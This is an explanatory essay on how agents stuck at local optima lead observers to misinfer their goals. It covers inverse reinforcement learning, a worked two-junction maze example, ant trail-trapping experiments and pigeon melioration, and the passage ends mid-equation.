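# Local optima and the misreading of goals from behaviour

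## How goals are read from behaviour, and how a local optimum misleads

A local optimum is a solution that no small change improves, although a better one exists elsewhere. Animals, evolving populations and machine-learning systems sometimes settle on such solutions. People who infer an agent's goal from its behaviour usually assume that the agent does about as well as it can. If it has settled on a local optimum, that assumption is false, and they may attribute to it a goal it never had. This problem arises for biologists studying what an animal's foraging maximises and for engineers trying to determine what goal a trained system has acquired.

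In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), the American psychologist William James compared iron filings with Romeo. Filings near a magnet fly to it and stick. If a card covers the poles, the filings press against it for ever, although they could reach the magnet by going round the card's edge. If a wall separates Romeo from Juliet, he climbs over it or finds another way. James also compared bubbles with a frog. Bubbles rising through water lodge under an upturned jar, while a frog in the same place swims back down, finds the rim and comes up outside. James saw "the fixed end, the varying means" in Romeo and the frog, and he made the choice of means to an end his criterion of mind.

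James used the card to explain why nobody now thinks that iron feels love. In the simplest form of the misreading discussed here, an observer assumes that filings always reach the best position open to them. Because the filings stopped at the card when the way round it was open, the observer would conclude that contact with the card attracts them. James also noted that a slight deflection at the start would have carried the bubbles past the jar, so where they ended up depended on where they began.

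*Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, an online essay, applies much the same test to two players of noughts and crosses. One searches ahead for the best move and the other looks up every move in a giant table, but they play identically. If the rules are reversed so that three in a row loses, the searching player still plays perfectly, while the table player loses to almost anyone. Passing such a test is good evidence of an aim, but failing it is harder to interpret, because a process that is increasing some quantity can still get stuck at an obstacle if it only takes steps that increase that quantity immediately.

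### Whose objective

An objective here means the quantity that someone takes a process or an agent to maximise. For a trained machine, it matters whose objective we mean. The intended objective is what the designer wants the system to achieve. The training reward is the number that the learning algorithm actually increases during training. The finished agent may also have a goal of its own, if something inside it selects its actions by aiming at an outcome.

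*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) makes the same distinctions under other names, and stresses that an agent may have no goal of its own. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle because a person searched through possible tools for one that would, but the cap itself does no searching. The paper also names the behavioural objective, which is what the system's behaviour appears to optimise and what a perfect inference from that behaviour would recover. This is the objective that observers infer, and for an agent at a local optimum it can differ from both the designer's intention and the training reward, even when those two agree.

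Natural selection plays very roughly the same role for animals as the learning algorithm does for machines. Behavioural ecologists model an animal's behaviour as maximising a quantity they call a currency, such as energy gained per minute.

A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose an action in each situation. For a stated objective, the global optimum is the best available policy, and a local optimum is a policy that no small change improves, although a very different policy may be better. An agent at a local optimum is like a walker in fog who only steps uphill and ends up on top of whichever hill she started on. A solution's basin is the set of starting points from which a learner ends at that solution. Start-dependence means that the final behaviour varies with the starting point while the objective stays the same. A stuck agent is one that has settled short of the global optimum for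 the objective it was improving on.

### From behaviour to reward

Reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and looks for a policy that earns a lot of reward. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from observed behaviour, given a model of how reward leads to behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, posed the problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review, describes their two motives as modelling how humans and animals learn and obtaining a reward from which an engineer could train a capable agent. Ng and Russell also thought that a reward function often describes behaviour much more compactly than a policy does.

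In the standard set-up the observer knows which situations can arise, which actions the agent can take and how actions change the situation. She has a record of situations s and the actions a that the agent took in them. For each candidate reward R she asks how probable the recorded actions would be if the agent had that reward, and she combines the answer with how plausible R seemed beforehand:

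P(R | record) ∝ P(R) × P(a₁ | s₁, R) × P(a₂ | s₂, R) × …

The factors P(a | s, R) reflect the observer's assumption about the agent's competence. They depend on which planner she thinks the agent uses, where a planner is any procedure, good or bad, that turns a reward function into a policy. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate list the three models of the planner that researchers use most: exact optimality, Boltzmann rationality, and causal entropy maximisation, a relative of the Boltzmann model for sequences of decisions. They regard all three as much simpler than the real relation between people's preferences and behaviour.

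Boltzmann rationality is the one that matters most here, under the plainer name of the noisily optimal model. It assumes that an agent picks options with probability proportional to the exponential of their value:

P(option) ∝ exp(β × value of the option)

The number β sets how closely choice follows value. At β = 0 the agent chooses at random, and when β is large it almost always chooses the best option. At β = 0.5, an option worth one unit more than another is about 1.65 times as likely to be chosen. The model describes an agent that usually chooses well but sometimes makes mistakes, more often small ones than large ones. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* that it does not model learning or exploration.

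Behaviour alone is not enough to identify an agent's goal, even when the behaviour is optimal. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch recall that more than one reward is consistent with an optimal policy, even if the observer knows that policy perfectly. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) derive bounds on what an observer can infer from behavioural data about how an agent will act in new surroundings. A local optimum causes a separate problem, because it can lead the observer to pick the wrong reward with great confidence, even when there are only two candidates and they are easy to tell apart in principle.

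### The faulty inference

Set out in steps, the reasoning goes like this:

1. The agent's behaviour is not the best available for objective A.
2. The behaviour is the best available for objective B.
3. So the agent pursues B.

Both premises can be true and the conclusion false. The argument must also assume, though observers seldom say so, that the agent's behaviour is the best available for whatever goal it pursues. If that assumption holds, step 1 rules out A. Otherwise, step 1 shows only that the agent falls short on A, which is what we would expect if it pursued A and got stuck at a local optimum.

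Step 2 is also much weaker than it looks, because every behaviour fits some objective. Hubinger and colleagues remark that a bottle cap behaves optimally for the objective of behaving like a bottle cap. The step supports the conclusion only when the observer had an independent reason to consider B.

It is sometimes reasonable to infer that an agent that does badly at A is pursuing B instead. A practised animal in its usual habitat, or a system after long training on an easy task, may well be near the best it could do. Some agents that do badly at A really are pursuing B, and an observer who never drew the conclusion would miss them. But the same reasoning also leads to B when the agent is pursuing A and is stuck at a local optimum.

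Formal definitions of goal-directedness can have the same problem. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, examine a definition under which a system is directed at a goal to the extent that its choices can be predicted by assuming it optimises for that goal. Random action scores lowest and uniquely optimal action scores highest. They object that a usable measure has to separate being optimised toward a goal from having the capacity to reach it. They discuss a repair by other researchers, who first estimate the agent's capabilities in controlled settings and then work out the best behaviour those capabilities allow. This repair does not fit agents stuck at a local optimum well. Such an agent may be able to take every action the better policy requires, but have no way to learn the whole policy. Rajcic and Søgaard also deny that any objective measure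 of goal-directedness is possible, but one can accept their point about capacity without accepting that claim.

People also read goals into learning agents when they use no formal method. In *Can You See How I Learn?* (2025), Hilpert, Hou and colleagues asked nine participants to think aloud while watching videos of a simple learning agent crossing a grid of ice with holes in it. Of the 264 statements recorded, 23 concerned the agent's goals. One inference was that the agent aimed to reach the exit "as safely as possible", although the reward contained no term for safety. The sample was tiny, and the interviewers asked what was going on in "the brain of the agent", which may have encouraged talk of aims. A follow-up with 34 participants used robots instead of a humanlike figure and collected 816 responses. *Grounding Insight* (2026) reanalysed these responses and found that observers often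 made the opposite error, mistaking exploration for randomness or for the absence of any goal. Neither study was specifically about local optima, but both suggest that an onlooker's first impression of what a learner is trying to do is a poor guide to its reward.

### A learner at two junctions

An example of the reference's own, which comes from no study, shows the mechanism in numbers small enough to check by hand. A learner walks through a maze with two junctions and turns right with the same probability p at each. Two right turns earn 10, two left turns earn 4, and a mixed route earns nothing. The learner goes right-right with probability p² and left-left with probability (1 − p)², so its expected payoff per trip is

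J(p) = 10p² + 4(1 − p)²

with slope 28p − 8. The slope is zero at p = 2/7, about 0.29, negative below that point and positive above it.

Suppose the learner repeatedly adjusts p in whichever direction raises the expected payoff, each time by one hundredth of the slope. If it starts at p = 0.2, where the slope is −2.4, it moves to 0.176, then to 0.145, and reaches 0 on the fifth adjustment. If it starts at p = 0.3, where the slope is only 0.4, it climbs slowly at first but reaches 1 on the sixteenth adjustment. The starting point is the only difference between the two cases, yet the learner that starts at 0.2 ends up permanently earning 4 a trip, while the one that starts at 0.3 earns 10.

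At p = 0, no small increase in p raises the learner's expected payoff. Raising p to 0.1 would lower it from 4 to 3.34, because an occasional right turn nearly always spoils a left-left trip and hardly ever completes a right-right one. The payoff returns to 4 only when p reaches 4/7. So left-left is a local optimum, and its basin is the set of starting values of p below 2/7. Starting values above 2/7 lead to right-right, the global optimum.

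The learner gets stuck at left-left because it varies one turn, or one probability, a little at a time. Having a separate probability for each junction, rather than a shared one, would not help, because changing either turn alone from left-left still produces a mixed route, which earns nothing. A learner that compared whole routes, and could switch from one to another in a single step, would have no local optimum in this maze. Whether a policy is a local optimum therefore depends on how the learner searches as well as on the rewards.

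### Two observers

Ada and Ben watch the learner after it has settled on left-left. They do not know its reward, and each gives equal probability to two hypotheses. The true one is that left-left gives a reward of 4 and right-right gives 10, and the other swaps these rewards.

Ada uses the noisily optimal model with β = 0.5 and treats each complete route as an option. Under the true rewards, right-right gets a weight of e⁵ (about 148), left-left gets e² (about 7.4), and each mixed route gets 1. Dividing each weight by the total, roughly 158, gives the probabilities below.

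| Route | True reward | Ada's probability under the true rewards | Swapped reward | Ada's probability under the swapped rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right-right | 10 | 94% | 4 | 4.7% |
| Left-left | 4 | 4.7% | 10 | 94% |
| Each mixed route | 0 | 0.6% | 0 | 0.6% |

A single left-left trip favours the swapped rewards by e⁵/e² = e³, or about 20 to 1. Each further trip multiplies Ada's odds by the same ratio, so after five trips her odds are e¹⁵, or about 3.3 million to 1, in favour of rewards the learner never had. Even if she had begun a million to one in favour of the true rewards, she would have favoured the swapped ones after the fifth trip. An observer who assumed exact optimality would do worse, because one left-left trip would give the true rewards probability zero.

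Ben models the learner, knowing that it nudges p uphill but not where it started. He treats all starts between 0 and 1 as equally likely. If the true rewards hold, the learner ends at left-left from any start below 2/7, so the probability of left-left is 2/7. If the swapped rewards hold, the expected payoff is 4p² + 10(1 − p)², its slope is 28p − 20, and the learner ends at left-left from any start below 5/7. The odds are therefore 5/7 to 2/7, or 2.5 to 1, for the swapped rewards. Once settled there, the learner goes left-left on every trip under either hypothesis, so the odds after five thousand trips are the same as after one.

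Ben also leans towards the wrong answer, but his evidence justifies it. Among many such learners, half with each set of rewards and all with random starts, five in every seven that settled on left-left would have the swapped rewards. This learner is one of the two in seven that don't. Unlike Ada, Ben still gives the truth a 29 per cent chance and knows what could change his mind, such as restarting the learner from a different p.

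His answer depends on his assumption about where learners start. If he knew that every learner began below one half, the odds would drop to 1.75 to 1. If they all began below 2/7, the odds would be even, since the learner would end at left-left whichever rewards it had. An observer who does not know how a learner started has to guess, and the guess can affect the conclusion as much as the behaviour does.

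### Why further trips harden the error

Ada's model treats each trip as a separate decision with its own chance of a slip. Under the true rewards, five left-left trips would then require five independent slips at 4.7 per cent each, a probability of about one in four million. But the learner went wrong only once, by starting on the wrong side of 2/7, and every later trip repeats the result, so Ada counts one piece of evidence five times. Noise averages out over a long record, but a persistent error does not, and her model can explain a persistent error only by inferring a different reward.

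The tendency is general. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, observe that maximum-likelihood methods tend to assign higher reward to the situations and actions an agent visits often, even when these do not reflect optimal behaviour. *GRAIL* (2026), which studies how to recognise an agent's goal from part of its path, reports that methods built on near-optimal behaviour treat systematic deviations as noise. A learner stuck in a local optimum deviates very systematically, so these methods are likely to misread its behaviour.

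Letting Ada estimate β instead of fixing it reduces the error but doesn't remove it. Suppose she uses the value of β that best fits the trips under each hypothesis. Under the true rewards, the best fit is about 0.03, which makes choices almost random and gives left-left a probability of just over a quarter. Under the swapped rewards, a very large β gives it a probability close to 1. The ratio falls from 20 to a little under 4 per trip, so after five trips she still favours the wrong rewards by nearly 1,000 to 1.

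She won't find this out by checking her forecasts either. Under the swapped rewards, left-left has a probability of 94 per cent on each new trip, and she sees left-left. Steinhardt and Evans make the general point in an essay on inverse reinforcement learning with a wrong model of the agent. Their example is a person who spends 99 days on a boring task for the sake of something important on day 100. An observer who concludes that this person enjoys boring tasks predicts correctly on 99 days out of 100.

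Steinhardt and Evans also ran a case that closely resembles Ada's, though its cause is procrastination. Alice has nine days to finish a tedious piece of work. She cares about finishing it, but puts it off each day until the last. An observer who assumes that Alice is optimal apart from random noise grows steadily surer that she does not care, and is very confident of it after six days of waiting. When Alice finally does the work, the estimate jumps back to roughly where it began, because the observer now attributes the entire sequence to a high level of noise. A second observer, who allowed for the possibility that Alice gives too much weight to the present, never became confident that she did not care. Alice corrected the first observer's estimate by acting on the ninth day, but a learner stuck at left-left never supplies such a correction.

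Ada could check her model by running it forwards in a case where she already knows the reward. If she knew the true figures for the maze, she would forecast right-right on 94 trips in 100 but see it on none. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022) state in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* that if the noisily optimal model cannot explain human behaviour when the reward is known, nobody can use it to infer the correct reward from behaviour alone. The check needs an agent of the same kind with a known reward, which is often easy to arrange for a trained machine but seldom for a wild animal.

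Allowing for an agent that is still learning is also not enough if one assumes that the learning succeeds. Abdel Sadek and colleagues study an observer who watches a learner improve. One of their two models requires the learner's average shortfall against the best policy to shrink towards zero, which excludes the learner at left-left because it loses 6 on every trip, for ever. The other model also excludes it, by requiring the learner's estimates of value to converge on the true ones. Levine and Koltun (2012), in *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples*, loosened a different assumption and required only that the demonstrations be locally optimal, as left-left is.

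### Other ways of falling short

An agent can keep doing badly for reasons that look like a local optimum from outside but are not one. These cases need different explanations and respond to different changes.

On a flat region, small changes make no noticeable difference. Suppose a maze has ten junctions and gives a reward of 10 for taking the right turn at all ten, and nothing otherwise. If p is the probability of taking the right turn at each junction, the expected reward is 10p¹⁰. At p = 0.1 that is one billionth, with a slope of one ten-millionth, so a learner there has almost nothing to follow, even though every small increase in p is an improvement. A learner nudged away from a local optimum comes back, because the slope on either side leads there, whereas on a flat region it stays where the nudge left it, or drifts. Rajcic and Søgaard give the limiting case of a mouse in a grid with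 no cheese, where all strategies are equally good and random wandering looks the same as a search for cheese.

A learner that fails to explore lacks information. Suppose a learner keeps an average payoff for each of the four complete routes, starts all four averages at zero, and always takes the route with the highest average. If its first trip happens to be left-left, it records 4 and never tries another route. It then makes the same trips as the stuck learner. It could switch to right-right in one step, but it has no record of that route's payoff. A single forced right-right trip would make it switch permanently. The same forced trip would not change the stuck learner, which follows the slope of the expected payoff, because at p = 0 that slope is −8 both before and after the trip.

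An agent that has all the relevant facts and has finished learning can still plan short-sightedly, giving too little weight, or none, to whatever lies beyond a certain number of steps. *Human irrationality* (2021) simulates such an agent on a grid with one reward nearby and a larger one further away. The agent looks at most four steps ahead, so it sees only the nearer reward and goes to it. An observer who assumes the agent is noisily optimal concludes that the nearer reward cannot be much smaller than the other, since an agent with normal foresight would otherwise have walked on. The mistake resembles Ada's but has a different cause. This agent makes the same choice wherever its learning starts, and it would go to the larger reward if it looked a few steps further ahead.

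## Ants that keep to the longer path

Many ants mark the way to food with a trail pheromone, a chemical that their nestmates can smell and tend to follow. A colony that forages this way can settle on a long route even when a short one is open. Ants are an unusually clear case of a stuck agent because an experimenter can measure both routes and open them in any order. They also raise a difficulty that the maze learner did not, because the agent is a colony and no single ant chooses the route.

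### How a trail becomes a choice

A scout that finds good food lays pheromone on its way back to the nest. Other ants follow the trail, and those that feed at the end of it add more pheromone. A stronger trail draws more ants, who strengthen it further. Evaporation counteracts this positive feedback. In *Key Factors for the Emergence of Collective Decision in Invertebrates*, Jeanson, Dussutour and Fourcassié (2012) stress that the members of such a group have only partial information and cannot compare the options, although the group usually ends up with the best one.

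Models of this process need a rule for what an ant does at a fork. If L and S are the amounts of pheromone on the long and the short branch, the usual choice function is

P(long) = (k + L)ⁿ / [(k + L)ⁿ + (k + S)ⁿ]

The number k sets how readily ants enter an unmarked branch, and n sets how sharply they respond to a difference between trails. In *Individual Rules for Trail Pattern Formation in Argentine Ants (Linepithema humile)*, Perna, Granovskiy and colleagues (2012) report that earlier researchers fitted forked-bridge experiments best with an n of about 2, and that an experiment with ants in a corridor gave an n of 4. When n is above 1, a somewhat stronger trail attracts disproportionately more ants.

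An example with invented numbers shows why that matters. Suppose k is 20, n is 2, each crossing adds one unit of pheromone, and evaporation holds the total on the two branches at 100 units. A trail keeps its strength when its share of the ants equals its share of the pheromone. An even split meets that condition but is unstable. At 51 units to 49, the stronger branch gets 51.4 per cent of the ants and pulls further ahead. The condition also holds when L × S = k², which here means about 96 units on one branch and 4 on the other, and the colony stays there. With n = 1, the same 96-to-4 split would attract only 83 per cent of the ants to the stronger branch, so the pheromone would drift back towards an even split.

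One-sided trails also need enough traffic. With n = 2, they exist only if total pheromone exceeds 2k, or 40 units in the example, so few ants or fast evaporation would leave the colony evenly divided. *The modelling cycle for collective animal behaviour* describes a similar transition on bridges whose branches lead to different food sources. As more ants leave the nest, they switch from choosing branches at random to forming a single trail, and then form two trails when the food becomes crowded.

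The choice function does not include the lengths of the branches. In this simple model, a short branch can therefore have an advantage only before a trail is established.

### The double bridge

Goss, Aron and Deneubourg (1989), in *Self-organized shortcuts in the Argentine ant*, tested colonies on a bridge with a short and a long branch between the nest and a food source. When both branches were open from the start, the colonies took the short one. When they added the short branch only after a colony had established a trail on the long one, most ants stayed on the long branch in most trials.

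Bonabeau, Dorigo and Theraulaz (2000), in *Inspiration for optimization from social insect behaviour*, plot results for Argentine ants given a short branch and a long branch twice its length. In 14 trials both branches were available from the start, and in another 18 the short branch was added 30 minutes after the long one. They explain that when both branches are new, the first ants back from the food are those that took the short branch both ways, so the short branch is marked at both forks before the long one. When the short branch is added later, the long branch is marked first. In the invented example, a colony with 100 units on the long branch and none on the short would send fewer than 3 ants in 100 down the new branch.

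Suppose an observer arrives an hour into the second arrangement. She sees two open branches leading to the same food and a steady column of ants on the longer one. If she assumes the colony does about as well as it can, she will conclude that it is not trying to save travel time. She might guess that something about the long branch attracts the ants, or that distance does not matter to them.

The first arrangement, in which colonies met both branches together, counts against both ideas. Colonies attracted to the long branch would have chosen it, and colonies indifferent to length would have chosen it about half the time. The two arrangements end with the same layout and differ only in the order of events, so the difference in behaviour is a case of start-dependence. An observer would need to watch many colonies to see this. Bonabeau and colleagues note that a colony offered both branches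 at once occasionally gets stuck on the longer one, when ants happen to mark it first. Someone who watched only that colony, even from beginning to end, would have no reason to suspect that it was stuck.

A third explanation is still possible. The ants might prefer a route they know, in which case staying on the long branch would be their goal. Opening both branches together cannot test this, because neither is familiar. A test has to separate the effect of the trail from the effect of the ants' own knowledge of the route.

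### Trail or memory

The standard explanation of trapping is that the old trail is too strong for a new one to compete with. The same explanation applies to choices between feeders. In a classic experiment, Beckers and colleagues found that colonies of *Lasius niger*, the black garden ant, did not switch from a poor feeder to a richer one that became available later. But foraging ants also remember where they have fed, and an ant returning to a remembered place looks much like one following a trail.

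Czaczkes and colleagues (2016), in *Private information alone can trigger trapping of ant colonies in local feeding optima*, set out to separate the effects of pheromone and memory. They gave *Lasius niger* colonies a choice between a poor and a good feeder, and a choice between a long and a short path to the same food. They ran each test with both cues present, with the pheromone removed, and with memory removed.

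Memory alone was enough to keep colonies at the poor feeder, but it did not trap them on the long path. Czaczkes and colleagues suggest that the ants had not formed detailed enough memories of the route. A liking for the familiar route would depend on such memories, so the result is evidence against the third explanation in this species, but not direct evidence about the Argentine ants in the original experiment.

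Pheromone trails help a colony come to favour the shorter path. If ants divided evenly between the paths in a test without pheromone, that would therefore not show that path length made no difference to the colony.

These results undermine the standard account for poor feeders, where ants can persist without a strong trail, but not for long paths. The feeder case is also a different kind of failure. An ant that keeps returning to a poor feeder from memory, and has never tasted the richer one, lacks information, like the learner that recorded one payoff and never tried another route. A single visit to the richer feeder might change her behaviour. An ant on a strongly marked path may try the short branch and still meet the old trail at the fork on her next trip. An observer who sees a colony persist with a worse option cannot tell which failure is responsible, and replacing the marked surface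 would end only the one caused by the trail.

Jeanson and colleagues warn of a related mistake, using computer simulations to show how an observer can wrongly attribute a choice between two alternatives to self-organised feedback. Researchers who thought the trail alone trapped ants at poor feeders were right about the colony's aim but at least partly wrong about the mechanism.

### Crowding at the feeder

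Laboratory feeders usually let as many ants drink as can reach them, but natural food sources often do not. Grüter, Schürch and colleagues (2012), in *Negative Feedback Enables Fast and Flexible Collective Decision-Making in Ants*, asked whether that difference creates the trap. They gave six *Lasius niger* colonies sugar solution through small holes, each wide enough for up to eight ants, and varied the number of holes.

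When two identical feeders had 9 or 27 holes each, most ants gathered at one of them, and in 11 of 12 trials it was the one that had been ahead after five minutes. When each had a single hole, the colonies divided almost evenly. Grüter and colleagues then opened a second feeder, with three times as many holes, 15 minutes after the ants had found the first. Colonies that had been crowding round one hole moved most of their foragers to the three-hole feeder within about 10 minutes. Colonies feeding from nine holes mostly stayed there when a 27-hole feeder opened.

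Evaporation is very unlikely to have caused such a fast switch, because the species' trail lasts at least 40 to 60 minutes. The switch was caused by ants that failed to get a drink. They were about 3.2 times as likely as fed ants to walk towards the other feeder, where they found room and began to lay a new trail. In a simulation with 500 ants, most had moved to the better feeder while the old branch still carried more pheromone, and the switch happened even when the old trail did not evaporate. The switch failed when the feeders were about two metres apart, because wandering ants seldom found the second one.

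The colonies that stayed at nine holes are weaker evidence of trapping than they seem. If few ants were being turned away there, the colonies had little to gain by switching to 27 holes. The experiment by Beckers and colleagues is less open to this objection, because a richer solution is better for an ant however much room she has.

Grüter and colleagues also cite field work in which colonies seemed to divide their foragers according to what each source yielded, with little of the near-irreversible commitment seen in the laboratory. Many wild ants live on honeydew from aphids, and a patch of aphids produces only a limited amount, which ordinarily keeps the feedback in check. Trapping may therefore be much rarer in the conditions under which trail-laying evolved. An observer who inferred from laboratory behaviour what selection had favoured would be generalising from feeders that lack this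 limit.

Other researchers have suggested that a colony with a concentrated trail gains by massing at one or a few sources because it can defend them against competitors. This objective has independent support, and if colonies are pursuing it, some of their apparent failure is success. The rapid move away from the crowded feeder does not rule this out, but it does show that a modest improvement in access can outweigh whatever value colonies place on holding a source.

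### Weak tendencies and strong majorities

Feedback can also mislead an observer when no ant is stuck. Dussutour, Deneubourg and Fourcassié (2005), in *Amplification of individual preferences in a social context*, studied ants' tendency to walk along walls. They hypothesised that the tendency is weak in a single ant, and that chemical trails amplify it until the colony responds strongly to features of its surroundings. If so, anyone who judged a single ant's preference for walls by the colony's traffic would greatly overestimate it.

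The invented bridge shows roughly how large the error can be. Suppose a wall runs along one of two equally long branches, and 55 ants in 100 would take the walled side if there were no trail. With the same k, n and total as before, a trail on that side ends up carrying about 97 per cent of the traffic. An observer who applied the noisily optimal model to individual ants would infer a difference in value about 17 times as large as the true one. If the branches were exactly alike, one of them would still end up with 96 per cent of the traffic, and the observer would infer nearly as strong a preference where there was none.

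Jeanson and colleagues collect cases in which groups faced two identical options and mostly used one, including the ant *Lasius niger*, tested 15 times on a bridge with two equal branches. Across many repetitions, groups settle on each option about equally often, which lets an experimenter tell feedback from preference. Counting more ants from the same colony does not help, because they are all following one early accident, just as every trip by the learner at left-left repeated its starting point.

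Even when ants consistently choose the same branch, they may not prefer it. In another experiment that Jeanson and colleagues describe, the two branches were covered with different papers, and *Lasius niger* mostly took the one with the lighter paper. Jeanson and colleagues attribute this to the paper's effect on how easily ants could detect the pheromone, a difference that feedback then amplified. The paper changed the colony's choice without changing the rules each ant followed.

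### Errors that free a colony

Ants often lose the trail. *Diverse Stochasticity Leads a Colony of Ants to Optimal Foraging* (2018) traces the "strategy of error" to Deneubourg and colleagues, who used numerical experiments to ask why so few *Tetramorium impurum* ants reached a food source by following a trail to it. Their answer was that stray ants sometimes find food that the trail would have led them past. A stray ant has failed if its goal was to reach the marked food, but the colony may do better when some ants stray.

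Dussutour, Beekman and colleagues (2009) tested whether errors can free a colony that has already committed itself, in *Noise improves collective decision-making by ants in dynamic environments*. They offered colonies of the big-headed ant, *Pheidole megacephala*, two food sources and changed the conditions during the trial. Unlike many other trail-laying species, these ants could choose the better source even after the change. The researchers' model fits the data both quantitatively and qualitatively. It combines the average effect of the feedback with random variation, and the colony needs both to track the better source efficiently. Meyer, Beekman and Dussutour (2008) had reported in *Noise-induced Adaptive Decision-Making in Ant-Foraging* that existing foraging models could not predict such switching.

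Errors keep the neglected option in use. On the hypothetical bridge, if one ant in ten ignored the trail and chose at random, the weaker branch's share of traffic would rise from 4 to about 13 per cent. If more than three in ten did so, traffic could not stay concentrated on one branch. Where one food source is richer, ants that stray to it lay more pheromone on their way home, so a few errors can start a new trail that overtakes the old one. But the same errors also lead ants away from a trail that is already the best available.

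It is less certain how far noise explains the behaviour of *Pheidole*. Grüter and colleagues mention that the species may also use two trail pheromones, which could help it to switch paths, but they consider the mechanism unsettled. They propose that evaporation, random errors and searching by unsuccessful ants could all free a colony from the longer path, at different speeds and in different layouts. Engineers add exploration to the training of artificial agents for a similar purpose.

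### The ant's goal and the colony's

"The ants prefer the long branch" could be a claim about each ant or about the colony, and evidence for one claim is poor evidence for the other. An ant at the fork responds to the pheromone in front of her. She may never have walked the short branch, and the choice function does not require her to represent the length of either. Saying that she prefers the long branch implies that she compared the two, which she had no means of doing. If some process inside her selects actions to achieve an outcome, that outcome could simply be reaching food, and following a well-used trail is a reasonable way to do that.

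The colony is a better candidate for having travel time as its objective, because natural selection acts on how well colonies feed themselves, and colonies offered both branches together usually take the short one. Here "goal" means what the process tends to achieve, and no ant needs to have that goal. The process can be indirect. Beckers, Deneubourg and Goss (1992) found that *Lasius niger* colonies selected the shorter of two paths, with a large majority of foragers using it. By comparing models with the data, they found that ants that turned back partway contributed much more to this selection than ants that laid pheromone in both directions.

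If the colony is treated as the agent, "local optimum" also fits the double bridge only loosely. Biologists use the phrase for a colony trapped on the long branch, but if a few ants moved to the short one, they would make quicker trips and the colony would collect slightly more food. The colony doesn't make this small improvement because the feedback depends on the strength of the trail, not on the food gained per hour. Unlike the learner in the maze, which kept increasing its own payoff until no small change would raise it further, the colony stops where the trail maintains itself. That is usually a good place when both branches open together, but a poor one when they don't.

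Even an individual ant's response to pheromone is hard to infer from the colony's behaviour. Perna and colleagues point out that researchers fitted the choice function to the overall outcome of bridge experiments, then took it as evidence that each ant responds disproportionately to a stronger trail. Those experiments did not record what individual ants did. Perna and colleagues filmed Argentine ants exploring an empty arena, estimated the pheromone at every point, and related it to the ants' movements. The ants turned according to the local concentration but hardly changed speed. The size of the turn followed the difference between the pheromone on the ant's two sides divided by their sum, which is a proportional response. Simulated ants with that rule still formed trails, and once Perna and colleagues allowed for random variation in direction, the rule produced the steep choice function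 seen in the bridge experiments.

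## Pigeons and people who take the better immediate payoff

An ant colony usually finds the short path by responding to the strength of trails, without measuring distance. Some psychologists explain the choices of single animals in a similar way. A pigeon with two keys to peck often divides its time between them in a way that gets it less food than it could have. On one account, it compares how much food each key currently yields and ignores how its own choices change those yields. People do much the same in some laboratory games.

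### Matching and melioration

The psychologist Richard Herrnstein described the underlying regularity in 1961, and it has since held approximately in hundreds of experiments on animals and people. The share of responses that an option receives equals the share of rewards that come from it. This is the matching law:

B₁ / (B₁ + B₂) = R₁ / (R₁ + R₂)

Here B₁ and B₂ are the numbers of pecks on the two keys, and R₁ and R₂ are the rewards obtained from them. The times spent on the keys, T₁ and T₂, tend to follow the same pattern. *The active time model of concurrent choice* points out that matching in time is equivalent to R₁/T₁ = R₂/T₂. An option's local rate is the rewards obtained from it divided by the time spent on it, so an animal that matches gets the same local rate from both options.

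The matching law describes where behaviour settles. Melioration, which Herrnstein and William Vaughan proposed in 1980, is a process that would take it there. The agent shifts its time towards whichever option has the higher local rate. *Melioration Learning in Two-Person Games* gives their formal version:

dp₁/dt = f(v₁ − v₂)

The share of choices going to option 1 is p₁, the local rates are v₁ and v₂, and f is an increasing function that equals zero when the rates are equal. The shifting stops when the rates are equal or when the agent spends all its time on one option.

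This rule works well when payoffs do not depend on past choices. In *Utility Maximization and Melioration*, Herrnstein, Loewenstein and colleagues (1993) examine cases where payoffs do depend on them. In their example, a person gets free caviar and free hamburger, and tires of caviar but not of hamburger. A meliorator eats caviar until it is no more enjoyable than hamburger, whereas someone who wanted the most pleasure overall would ration it. Herrnstein and colleagues call the neglected effect of a person's choices on his own later payoffs an internality.

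Experimenters create an internality for pigeons by pairing two kinds of key. A ratio key gives a reward after a number of pecks that varies around an average. An interval key makes a reward available after a certain time, and the reward stays available until the bird collects it. The longer a bird spends on the ratio key, the more likely the interval key is to give a reward at the next visit, but time spent on the interval key doesn't affect the ratio key.

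An example with invented numbers shows how melioration lowers the total. Suppose the ratio key pays 2 rewards for each minute the bird spends on it, and one reward a minute becomes available on the interval key. If the bird checks the interval key often enough, it collects that reward however little time it spends there. A bird that spends a share x of its time on the interval key therefore gets a total of 1 + 2(1 − x), or 3 − 2x, rewards a minute.

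| Share of time on the interval key | Local rate on the interval key | Local rate on the ratio key | Total per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 2 | 2.8 |
| 25% | 4 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 50% | 2 | 2 | 2.0 |

A meliorating bird that starts with 10 per cent of its time on the interval key gets five times the local rate of reward there that it gets on the other key, so it shifts more time to the interval key. It stops shifting at 50 per cent, where each key gets half the time and supplies half the rewards, as the matching law requires. The bird is then losing 0.8 rewards a minute, or 29 per cent of what it could have had. Herrnstein and colleagues report that real animals on similar schedules may lose between a quarter and a third of the available rewards.

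### Where the rule stops

The resting point in this example is not a local optimum of total reward. If the bird moved one per cent of its time from the interval key back to the ratio key, its total would rise from 2.00 to 2.02 a minute. Further small shifts would keep raising the total until the bird visited the interval key too rarely to collect that key's rewards promptly.

The same holds more generally. If x is the share of time on option 1, the total is W = x·v₁ + (1 − x)·v₂, and its slope is

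dW/dx = (v₁ − v₂) + [x·v₁′ + (1 − x)·v₂′]

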